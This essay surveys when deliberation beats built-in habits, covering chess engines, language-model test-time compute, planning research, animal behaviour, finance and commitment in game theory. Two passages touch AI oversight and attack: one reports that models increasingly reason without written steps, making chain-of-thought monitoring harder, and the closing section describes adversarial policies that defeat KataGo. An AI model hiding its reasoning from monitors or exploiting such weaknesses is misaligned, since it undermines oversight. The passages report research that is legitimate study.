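The strongest chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. These ratings are on a different scale from the 2895 figure, so the difference between them would mean little.

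Search helps less when the task is to predict what people will do. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that guess which move a human player chose. Adding search to an earlier program raised its accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. The paper's own network reached 57.1% without search and was less than a quarter of the size. People often miss the best move, so finding it does not reveal which move they played.

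### Language models that reason before answering

A language model can use runtime computation to write out a long chain of reasoning, or to try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose a small model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts and a large one on 30%, but each attempt by the large model takes ten times as much computation. With the computation needed for two attempts by the large model, the small model can make twenty. The chance of at least one success is 51% for the large model and 88% for the small one. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), well-allocated runtime computation can let smaller models beat larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks, though the gain varies with the task and the search method.

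The small model's advantage disappears if nobody can tell which of the twenty attempts is right. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical version of this problem, in which a model draws several candidate answers and a second system scores them. Extra candidates helped more than extra training when the scoring was good and the task was easy enough, but this advantage shrank as the task got harder. This suggests that hard problems don't always call for more thought. A model that almost never produces a right answer gains little from a few more tries, and may need better training first.

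Developers who expect a model to use a lot of compute at runtime should also train it differently. Their usual rule balances the model's size against the amount of text it learns from, to get the best predictions from a given amount of training compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also counts the compute used by repeated attempts. The best choice is then a smaller model trained on far more text than the usual rule recommends, because each attempt takes less compute. This result held up after further training on examples. So developers who plan for deliberation may use more training compute for a model of a given size, to reduce the compute that each step of deliberation takes.

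Longer reasoning takes more computation, which Hubinger's model leaves out. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measured how this computation grows by testing DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of open models that reason in writing, on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled size. As problems got bigger, the amount the models wrote grew as a power law, and their chance of success fell roughly exponentially. If such a model solves 80% of problems of one size, it might solve about 64% of problems twice as big. Larger models could handle bigger problems, with diminishing returns, but they needed no fewer tokens. Each solution therefore took more computation, because a larger model uses more for each token. Newer models may be more efficient.

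OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, and its later models seem to need written reasoning for fewer tasks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their underlying predictor has a lower *perplexity*, meaning it predicts text more accurately. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link.

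These findings suggest that some of the work is moving back from runtime into the weights. A model that once needed a page of algebra may now give the answer directly, as an experienced accountant might recognise a common error without redoing the sums. But a model that writes nothing down may still be computing a lot at runtime. OpenAI found that some changes to a network's design also improve unwritten reasoning. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a loop that passes information through the same layers several times, which may be one such change. A loop adds runtime computation without adding text, so we can't tell from unwritten reasoning alone how much of an answer was ready in advance.

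### Turning deliberation into habit

Deliberation can also produce the examples from which a system learns its habits. AlphaZero and Leela do this in a cycle. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela's network suggests moves to explore and predicts who will win from each position the search reaches. The search visits a move more often if the network suggested it strongly or if it leads to promising positions, and the engine plays the most-visited move. The network then trains on the games.

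Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search makes 400 visits and finds that the second move is better than it looked, so it splits the visits 100, 260 and 40 among the three moves. Training then nudges the network's probabilities towards 25%, 65% and 10%. Next time, the network gives the second move a higher probability from the start, and the search can use its visits to look further ahead. The search is a bit stronger than the network on its own, so the network can keep improving by training on the search's results. Repeating this cycle took AlphaZero from random play to superhuman strength.

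Ruoss and colleagues did something similar in a single pass by training a network on Stockfish's estimates, a process known as *distillation*. Those estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, or about a second and a half for each of some 530 million positions. The network would therefore have to play about 530 million moves, or 13 million games at 40 moves each, to save as much Stockfish computation as went into teaching it. That leaves out the computation needed to train and run the network, which is still a weaker player than Stockfish. They wanted to know how much of a search a network could absorb, not to save money, and they concluded that perfect distillation was still out of reach.

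Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why a network trained to copy a search may play badly when it can't search. The number of times the search visits a move is only a rough guide to how well that move works for a player that can't search. The training games also come from a player that could search, so the network has seen few of the awkward positions that its own weaker play leads to. The Atari networks that learned from another player's games had a similar problem.

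Practice without search can correct some of this. Miłosz and colleagues had a network trained with Leela's search play against itself, choosing each move without searching. After about 2,000 rounds of training, it solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength held steady or rose slightly. Another copy, trained only on puzzles, improved more at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in play. When the original network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time, so a brief search comparing its top two moves might have found many of those moves.

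Developers distil language models too, but the distilled models can learn to work through a problem, whereas the chess network learned to predict the results of doing so. DeepSeek made the models in Eliassi-Rad's study by training smaller networks on the written reasoning of a larger one. The smaller networks learned to reason at length, and they still write more for bigger problems.

Search remains useful even when habits improve, at least in chess. Leela, an engine that already used search, gained more than 100 rating points when Monroe and colleagues built in their new kind of network. New versions of major engines rarely gain more than 50. With its better first guesses, Leela went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

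## Which environments reward deliberation?

Chess suits deliberation unusually well. The position stays the same while the engine thinks, the rules specify exactly what each move does, and a better move can win the game. Most environments lack at least one of these advantages. Researchers have studied how much each one matters, using block-stacking puzzles, toy cars, online games, simulated hunts, stock-market records and fruit flies.

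### A stored answer for every situation

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, deliberation is more valuable when an environment has more situations that need different responses. AI researchers argued over an extreme case in the late 1980s. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed giving a robot a response to every situation it could meet. One example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocks them over. An ordinary plan is a list of steps, which fails when the baby undoes one of them. A *universal plan* assigns an action to every arrangement of the blocks, so the robot only has to look at the blocks and take the assigned action.

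*Universal Planning* (Ginsberg, 1989) objected that such plans would be impossibly large. Suppose the robot has *n* sensors, each of which reads yes or no. There are then 2ⁿ possible situations. Even if the plan only has to decide whether to act, it can give either answer in each situation, so the number of possible plans is 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ. An engineer with *g* logic gates, each with two inputs, can build at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1) different circuits. Every plan needs its own circuit, so to be able to build any plan the engineer needs enough gates to satisfy

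$$16^{g}\,(g+n)^{2g+1} \;\ge\; 2^{2^{n}}$$

That takes about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 15 billion with 40. Ginsberg accepted that a robot could store responses to all reasonably likely situations, but concluded that it would have to think about the rest when they arose.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument applies to arbitrary plans, where the right responses to different situations are unrelated. The same argument would prove that vision is impossible, because an image has so many pixels. Real tasks have patterns. To show how much these patterns help, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them using a circuit of 152 gates and a simple visual system.

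The visual system has a handful of markers that the circuit can move around the scene. Blockhead puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack it is copying and another on any spare block with the same label. It moves any blocks on top of the spare one to the table, one at a time, without identifying them. It then adds the spare block to the copy and moves the first marker up by one block. Most of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements differ only in ways that don't affect the next action, so Blockhead never has to tell them apart. The 152 gates don't include visual processing, though, because the program read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation.

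Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, found the same effect more generally. There are roughly *N*ᴺ arrangements of *N* blocks, but the size of a universal plan grows only as *N*³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 multiplies the arrangements by about 10¹⁶ and the plan by eight. The plan stays small because its rules contain variables, so a rule such as "clear whatever is on top of the block you need" works for any block.

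Patterns don't always make stored plans practical. Jonsson and Bäckström proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) that for some planning problems, no universal plan can be both small and fast, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe. "Small" and "fast" here mean that the plan's size and running time grow as a power of the problem's size, not exponentially. The proof takes a logic puzzle, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and turns it into a planning problem in which the plan sets the values and ticks off the conditions. A small, fast universal plan would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which the conjecture rules out.

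Either requirement is easy to meet alone. An enormous table gives quick answers, and a small program can deliberate by working out a whole plan at every step, carrying out the first action and starting again. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended a compromise that uses more storage to save time. By then the two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) noted that both sides seemed to agree on the difference between specifying an action for every situation and storing the results of earlier planning for some situations.

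Ginsberg gave chess as a case where no plan of reasonable size would work, because moving one piece by a square can change the best move completely. Ruoss and colleagues have since trained a network to play without a tree search, which suggests that Ginsberg was too pessimistic, although the network is still weaker than the engine it learned from.

### When to reconsider

A changing world can make a plan obsolete before an agent finishes it. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this in Tileworld, a simulated grid where agents score points at holes that appear and disappear. A "bold" agent finished each plan before making another, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered after every step. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious agent wasted time reviewing plans that were still good. When the world changed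 quickly, the cautious agent could do better by dropping a hopeless plan or noticing a new opportunity.

A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a hole is ten steps away and each review takes as long as half a step. If the hole has a 2% chance of vanishing at each step, the bold agent wastes 0.9 steps on average walking towards a hole that has gone, while the cautious agent spends the time of 4.6 steps on reviews. If the chance is 20%, the bold agent wastes 5.5 steps and the cautious agent spends only 2.2 on reviews, because it usually gives up early. The length of a review matters as much as the speed of change. If a review took only a twentieth of a step, the cautious agent would lose less time in both cases.

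*Reactive Deliberation* (Sahota, 1994) describes a similar comparison using real machines. Two radio-controlled cars played one-on-one soccer on a pitch about the size of a large dining table. One controller constantly compared possible actions, such as shooting, clearing the ball and defending the goal, and could interrupt the current one. Another compared them only when an action ended or ran out of time. A third ignored the state of the game and switched between attack and defence on a timer. All three used the same software components, so they differed mainly in how they decided what to do next.

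In ten-minute games, the controller that constantly reconsidered beat the one that waited 7–4 and the timer 11–1. The one that waited beat the timer 6–3. Sahota thought this ranking was probably reliable, but there were very few games. If each goal were equally likely to go to either side, a given side would do at least as well as 7–4 in about 27% of 11-goal games, and at least as well as 11–1 in about 0.3% of 12-goal games. A match between two identical timer controllers ended 8–2, so luck could also produce a lopsided score. The tournament is therefore good evidence that responding to the state of the game helps, but weak evidence that constant reconsideration beats waiting for an action to end.

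Language-model agents can also reconsider too often. Paglieri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found that planning before every action used a lot of computation and made agents worse at long tasks, although agents that never planned did badly too. They trained models to decide when a new plan was worth making. These models did better in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools.

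### Deciding before it is too late

The computation needed to plan ahead grows quickly with the number of moves considered. An animal that can move in four directions has 4 options for its next move, 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, and about 268 million of fourteen. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulated a prey animal trying to cross a grid to safety while a predator hunted it. The shortest route was fourteen moves, but the prey could imagine at most 5,000 states per decision, so it could look only about six moves ahead.

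Mugan and MacIver suggest that a lack of time is one reason fish seem to plan less than mammals and birds. Animals can see about 100 times further in air than in water, so a fish that spots a predator may have around a second to respond, while a land animal may have a hundred times as long. A specialised nerve cell, the Mauthner cell, helps fish escape by shortening their reaction time. The Mauthner circuit is missing in vertebrates that evolved after amphibians, possibly because such quick reactions mattered less on land.

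Engineers can avoid some of the conflict by letting a system act while it plans. Sahota's controller had two parts that ran at the same time. A fast part followed a path, chased the ball or stayed between the ball and the goal, using calculations short enough to keep up with the game. A slower part worked out what the car should do next and how. The car could keep defending with built-in behaviour while the slower part worked out whether to attack.

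*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen et al., 2025) tested a similar arrangement with language models. The models played games that kept running while they reasoned, at varying levels of difficulty and time pressure. Models that reasoned briefly responded in time but often played poorly, while models that reasoned at length could find a good move too late for it to be useful. A system that ran both kinds of reasoning in parallel did better than either alone as the games got harder and the time got shorter.

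### What there is to gain from foresight

Planning brings no extra reward if every choice leads to much the same result. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) showed in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* that this was true of a standard laboratory game for measuring how much people plan. In their version, a player chooses between two spaceships. One flies to a red planet 70% of the time and a purple planet 30% of the time, and the other has the opposite odds. On each planet the player chooses between two aliens, each with a chance of having treasure that drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

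Suppose the player takes the ship that usually goes to the red planet, lands on the purple one by chance and finds treasure. A player who acts from habit, repeating whatever worked last time, takes the same ship again. A player who plans takes the other ship, because it is more likely to go to the purple planet. Researchers can therefore use the game to distinguish habit from planning. In simulations by Kool and colleagues, however, planning made almost no difference to how much treasure the player earned, although researchers had assumed it would earn more.

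To see why, suppose that the best alien on the purple planet has treasure 60% of the time and the best one on the red planet 50%. The right ship leads to treasure 57% of the time and the wrong one 53%. Kool and colleagues identified five features of the game that keep the advantage of planning small:

- The aliens' odds are too similar.
- The odds change so slowly that habits can keep up.
- Ships often go to the wrong planet.
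- A choice of aliens on each planet makes up for some of the bad choices of ship.
- A single win or loss reveals little about an alien's odds.

They redesigned the game to remove all five. Each ship now always flew to the same planet, each planet had one alien, and the alien gave between −4 and 5 points, with larger changes from round to round. Players started each round with one of two pairs of ships, and each pair had one ship for each planet. If the red planet was giving a lot of points, a player who planned could use that knowledge with either pair, while a player acting from habit had to learn about each pair separately.

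The researchers analysed results from 381 people, about half of whom played each game. They used each person's choices to estimate how much that person planned, on a scale from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure planning). In the old game, planning was only weakly correlated with reward (0.10, which could be chance). In the new one, the correlation was 0.55, and the estimated average reward per round rose from 0.58 points for pure habit to 1.25 for pure planning. People also planned more when planning increased their reward, with a median score of 0.48 in the new game compared with 0.27 in the old one.

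The players chose how much to plan, so those who planned more may have earned more partly because they paid closer attention. But the same pattern appeared in simulations that varied only the amount of planning. No single feature of the game explained the pattern in these simulations. Changing any one of the five had little effect, and the game with all five changes rewarded planning far more than any version with four.

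In the simulations, faster change favoured deliberation only up to a point. When the aliens' odds could range from 0 to 100%, planning had its greatest advantage at a typical change of about 20 percentage points per round. Habits had time to adjust to slower change, while much faster change meant that the odds a planner had just learned no longer held by the next round.

Mugan and MacIver found a similar peak when they varied the amount of clutter in their simulated hunts. They generated 200 grids, ranging from no obstacles to dense obstacles. Before each move, a planning prey simulated how it and the predator might move next. A habit-driven prey chose from routes that had previously brought a planning prey to safety, favouring the most successful, and followed the chosen route to the end wherever the predator went.

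In Mugan and MacIver's simulations of prey evading a predator, planning clearly beat habit only in moderately cluttered terrain, where open patches lay next to closed ones. There the prey could hide behind an obstacle or lure the predator to the wrong side of it, and the best route depended on where the predator went. Habit worked about as well as planning in open terrain, where the prey that escaped usually ran along the edge, and in dense terrain, where there were few routes to choose from. The terrain where planning helped most looked like savanna, and Mugan and MacIver speculate that such terrain may have helped planning evolve after vertebrates moved onto land.

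The habit in these hunts was more rigid than many real habits. A reflex to turn away from an approaching predator also needs no planning, and might have narrowed the gap. The predator also followed fixed rules, so it could not learn to exploit the way the prey planned.

Mugan and MacIver also tested a prey that acted from habit in poorly connected places, such as a corridor, and planned when it entered a well-connected one, where it had many ways to go. In complex terrain, its survival rate did not differ significantly from that of a prey that planned every move. A designer who knows where the difficult choices are can reserve computation for them.

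### Planning with a poor model

The simulated prey had a perfect map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, but it still needed to know where the predator was. When Mugan and MacIver limited its sight to between one and five squares in the terrain that had rewarded planning most, the planning prey did no better than a habit-driven one with long sight. The planning prey often lost track of the predator and had to plan for an average of all the places where the predator might be, which led to fatal mistakes.

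Investors face a similar problem. Finance theory has methods for calculating the best mix of assets from their average returns, how much each return varies, and how the returns move together. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 such methods with dividing the money equally. Across seven sets of market data, none consistently gave a better return for the risk than equal division.

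The calculations would give the best mix if their inputs were right. But with 25 assets, the standard method needs 350 estimates (25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 measures of how pairs of assets move together), which investors typically make from five or ten years of data. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal division among 25 assets. With 50 assets, it would need about 6,000 months.

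Searching for the best option makes errors in the estimates matter more. Suppose ten funds all have a true expected return of 5%, but the estimate for each is typically off by 3 percentage points. On average, the fund that looks best will appear to return about 9.6%. An optimiser that puts most of the money into it still earns 5% on average, and takes on more risk than if it had spread the money around. With a hundred funds, the best-looking one appears to return about 12.5%. So a more thorough search can lead to more overconfident choices if the estimates don't improve too.

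The data somewhat favoured equal division because most of the assets were already collections of many shares, so a poor mix did less harm. Among individual shares, where one company might fail, a careful choice could matter more. Optimisation would also work better with longer records or better ways to limit estimation errors.

Sahota found that the soccer cars needed an internal model to drive accurately at a metre per second, although the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that robots should do without such models because "the world is its own best model". The software also had to predict where the ball was going in order to chase it. A model can be good enough to predict the next second even if it would be useless for long-range forecasts. The cars could correct small errors almost immediately by looking again, whereas an investor may not discover for years that an estimate was wrong.

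### Instinct and learning

Animals show a related trade-off between instinct, which evolution fixes before birth, and learning, which depends on experience. Like deliberation, learning delays the choice of response until the animal has more information, though the two differ because an animal can learn a habit. A common view is that changeable environments favour learning and constant ones favour instinct.

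The biologist David Stephens argued that this view does not distinguish change between generations from change within a lifetime. If the best food differs from one generation to the next, an inherited preference will often be wrong. But if it changes from day to day, an animal gains little from learning what was best yesterday. He concluded that learning is most useful when conditions change between generations but stay fairly stable within a lifetime.

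The trade-off is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a fly can lay its eggs on orange or pineapple, and orange is the better choice in a share *F* of generations, where *F* is more than half. Early in its life, the fly has an experience that correctly indicates the better fruit with probability *R*. If the experience points to pineapple, the fly should trust it over an inherited preference for orange when

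$$R(1-F) > F(1-R), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad R > F$$

If orange is better in 70% of generations and experience is right 90% of the time, a fly that learns makes the right choice 90% of the time and a fly with a fixed preference for orange 70%. If experience is right only 60% of the time, the fixed preference is better. It is also better if experience is right 90% of the time but orange is the right choice in 95% of generations. These figures ignore the drawbacks of learning, such as time and mistakes, which would make a fixed preference more attractive.

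Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested a model of this kind on fruit flies. Over 30 generations, they varied how reliable the flies' experience was and how predictable the best action was. Some patterns of change led the flies to evolve better learning while others selected against it, which was direct evidence that change alone does not favour learning.

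Evolution can also prepare animals to learn some things more easily than others. Rats readily associate a taste with sickness, or a light and sound with an electric shock, but have more trouble when the pairings are swapped. According to the review *Origins of Knowledge*, a later experiment by Dunlap and Stephens supported the idea that these biases come from how reliable each association was in the species' past. For dozens of generations, they exposed flies to a bitter taste paired with a colour or a smell, and the reliability of each pairing affected what the flies' descendants learned.

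The same reasoning applies to machines that a company designs once and sells to many customers. If traffic rules differ between cities but rarely change within one, a delivery robot should learn the local rules when it arrives. If every city has the same rules, the company might as well build them in. If a city changed its rules every day, the robot would have to look them up each morning.

### The features compared

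| Feature of the environment | What it favours | Evidence | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many situations that need different responses | Deliberation | Ginsberg's counting argument; Jonsson and Bäckström's proof | Patterns that let a few rules cover many situations, as in Chapman's Blockhead |
| Plans quickly become obsolete | Frequent reconsideration | Kinny and Georgeff's Tileworld; weaker evidence from Sahota's soccer games | Slow or costly thinking, or change too fast to predict |
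| Little time to decide | Built-in behaviour | Escape reflexes in fish; language models in games that don't pause | A fast controller that acts while a slower one plans |
| Choices with very different results | Deliberation | The redesigned game of Kool and colleagues | Similar payoffs, unreliable actions or uninformative results |
| Several good routes, depending on what a pursuer does | Deliberation | Mugan and MacIver's moderately cluttered terrain | Open or very dense terrain, where the same few routes keep working |
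| Poor information or an inaccurate model | Simple fixed rules | DeMiguel and colleagues' investment data; Mugan and MacIver's prey with short sight | More data, fewer quantities to estimate, or quick correction of errors |
| Conditions that change between generations but not within a lifetime | Learning over instinct | Dunlap and Stephens's fruit flies | Unreliable experience, or the same best choice in nearly every generation |

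## Can deliberation be a handicap when others react to it?

The location of roadworks doesn't depend on which route a driver usually takes, but a rival firm may choose its actions by predicting what its competitor will do. Against such a rival, a firm that always picks the best available action can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule.

Suppose a town has one bus company, and a newcomer is considering starting another. If the newcomer stays out, the incumbent earns 3 and the newcomer earns 0. If the newcomer enters and the incumbent accepts it, each earns 1. If the incumbent fights by cutting fares below cost, each loses 1.

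An incumbent that deliberates once the newcomer has entered will accept, because 1 is better than −1. The newcomer can work this out beforehand, so it enters, and the incumbent gets 1. Now suppose the incumbent's pricing software automatically undercuts any rival, and the newcomer knows that nobody can switch it off. Entering would cost the newcomer 1, so it stays out, and the incumbent gets 3 without a price war. The deliberating incumbent gets less even though it makes no mistake, because the newcomer correctly predicts its sensible choice.

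An incumbent with 20 towns earns 20 by accepting every newcomer, but would earn 56 if fighting the first deterred the other 19. In the last town, though, a deliberating incumbent will accept, because nobody is left to deter. Since everyone knows this, fighting in the nineteenth town deters nobody either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, found this conclusion disturbingly far from how people would plausibly behave. In 1982, two pairs of economists showed that fighting early can make sense if newcomers suspect that the incumbent might be the kind that always fights. A deliberating incumbent can then profit by imitating one with a fixed rule of fighting every newcomer.

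### Giving up a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of such commitments in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

One of its examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer can't convincingly refuse to pay more, because the seller knows they would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which they forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them. If the seller would rather sell for $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets the house at that price.

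Giving up a choice can also protect against threats. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, which leave a robber little to gain by threatening a clerk, since the clerk can't open the vault. He also mentions a rule at Yale that stopped instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it.

### Rules and discretion

The same problem can arise between a government and citizens who want the same thing. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this and build, so the public pays for flood defences it would have been better off not needing. If the government could commit to never protecting the area, people who knew this would not move in.

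Their main example is inflation. Employers and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, wages buy less, firms hire more people and unemployment falls. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, expresses this as

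$$u = u^{*} - \alpha(\pi - \pi^{e})$$

Here *u* is unemployment, *u*\* its normal rate, *π* inflation and *π*ᵉ the inflation people expect. The constant *α* measures how much surprise inflation reduces unemployment. The policymaker wants unemployment at *ku*\*, somewhat below its normal rate, and inflation at zero. The penalty for missing these targets is

$$\frac{1}{2}(u - k u^{*})^{2} + \frac{1}{2}\gamma\pi^{2}$$

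where *γ* is the weight on inflation. If the policymaker chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, and they predict the choice correctly, the result is

$$\pi = \frac{\alpha(1-k)u^{*}}{\gamma}$$

Suppose that unemployment is normally 6%, the policymaker wants 4%, *α* is 1 and *γ* is ½. If people expect no inflation, the policymaker's best choice is inflation of 1.3%, which lowers unemployment to 4.7%. But if people expect 1.3%, the best choice is 2.2%, and so on. Expectations match policy only when inflation reaches 4%, and unemployment is then back at 6%. A policymaker who had to keep inflation at zero would have the same unemployment without the inflation.

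This policymaker, who Kydland and Prescott stress is neither stupid nor short-sighted, makes the best choice each time given what people already expect. But those expectations depend on how people think the policymaker will choose, and by the time the policymaker chooses, it is too late to influence them. Economists call this *time inconsistency* because a plan that was best when announced is no longer best when it is time to carry it out.

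Kydland and Prescott therefore recommended rules simple enough for everyone to notice when a policymaker breaks them. They also suggested that changes to the rules should take effect only after two years. But a simple rule can't respond to events nobody foresaw. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a rule such as a fixed rate of inflation could make output fluctuate so much that discretion would be better.

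### When a commitment works

A commitment has to be visible to deter the newcomer. If the newcomer thinks the incumbent will fight with probability *p*, it expects to earn 1 − 2*p* by entering, so it stays out only if *p* is more than a half. If the incumbent has installed the undercutting software secretly, the newcomer enters and the price war begins, which is the incumbent's worst result.

Economists disagree about how clearly the other side has to see the commitment. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in observing the first move removes the advantage of moving first. Suppose a firm builds a larger factory than it would otherwise want, hoping that a rival will build a smaller one. If the rival is already sure that the factory is large, it will dismiss any report of a small one as an error. The firm could then save money by building a small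 factory, so the rival has no good reason to be sure.

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* argues in response that this result depends on neither side choosing at random between actions. If they can do so and the noise is small, there is also an outcome close to the one with perfect observation. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of looking at the first move can make commitment worthless among perfectly rational players, but commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational. Real rivals make mistakes, so a little noise or a small cost of looking probably matters less in practice than in Bagwell's model.

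The commitment must also be hard to undo. Schelling points out that the seller of the house could find the person who took the buyer's bet and offer a small sum to cancel it. That person might well accept, because the bet pays nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Betting with many people would make this harder.

Whether a commitment helps also depends on the opponents. Suppose a share *q* of newcomers enter whatever the incumbent does, perhaps because they haven't noticed the software or don't believe it will stay on. The incumbent that always fights earns 3 from each newcomer that stays out and loses 1 to each that enters, so it averages 3 − 4*q* per newcomer. The deliberating incumbent earns 1 from each newcomer. Always fighting is better only if fewer than half of the newcomers enter regardless.

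Opponents can make commitments too. If the buyer commits to paying no more than $16,000 while the seller commits to accepting no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have preferred one. Hadfield and Koh's stubborn AI negotiators could lose deals in the same way.

### Deliberating first, then binding oneself

Schelling's buyer is a capable agent who deliberates, sees that the freedom to pay more is a disadvantage, and gives it up. The bus company could likewise deliberate about whether to install the software. These examples therefore show that the best time to deliberate can be before the other side acts, and that it can then help to be unable to reconsider, but not that it is better to have no goals or foresight.

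An agent can reduce this handicap and still deliberate if it commits to a different goal. In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed putting an independent central bank under someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example above, raising *γ* from ½ to 2 cuts inflation from 4% to 1% and leaves unemployment at 6%. Unlike a fixed rule, this central banker can still respond to a recession. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, studies of central banks support the prediction that such reforms can lower inflation without raising average unemployment.

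Binding oneself is not always possible. Schelling notes that it may depend on who is bargaining, where they live and what the law will enforce. It also has to happen before the other side commits. If the bus company installs its software after the newcomer has committed to entering, the software only guarantees a price war.

A clever agent may also find it harder to convince others that it can't back down. As Schelling observes, a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. A rival can inspect a simple pricing rule, but it may doubt that a commitment would bind an agent that is good at getting round obstacles. The agent could commit to a more flexible rule with many exceptions, but each exception makes it harder for others to check that the agent is following the rule. A system with simple built-in behaviour can therefore keep an advantage even over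 an agent that knows the value of commitment.

### When opponents learn the rule

The bus company benefits from being predictable because the newcomer's best response is to stay out. In Go, one player's win is the other's loss, so the opponent's best response is the one that is worst for the player, and being predictable can't help and often hurts. For example, someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose every game once the opponent notices. Consistent preferences protect an agent from accepting a series of trades that leaves it worse off, but they don't protect it from this kind of exploitation.

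Some fixed rules can't be exploited. A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random, with equal chances, can say so without giving the opponent an advantage. But Go is far too complex for anyone to compute a perfect strategy, so any practical program probably has weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

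Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could query the network for its suggested moves in any position. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

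A second attacker exploited a subtler weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and the attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. Yet it was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time.

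Search gave KataGo only partial protection. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far better than the best humans. It won 82% at a million positions and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Examining ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search probably didn't help more because it relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches, and the network misjudged the rings. Looking further ahead helps only if the search gets close enough to the capture for the danger to become obvious.

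KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the trap to its training. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other was a Go program with a different type of network. New attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

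The table shows how much search helped against three of the attackers. Some of the figures come from two web pages about the research, *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker's win rate with less search by KataGo | Attacker's win rate with more search by KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before training against the trap | 97% at 4,096 positions | 72% at 10 million |
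| December 2023, after training on examples of the trap | 65% at 4,096 positions | 27% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% at 512 positions | 4% at 4,096 |

In the last row, eight times as much search almost stopped the attack. But a different attacker still won 42% of games against the same version, even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move. Search seems to work much better when training has corrected part of the weakness.

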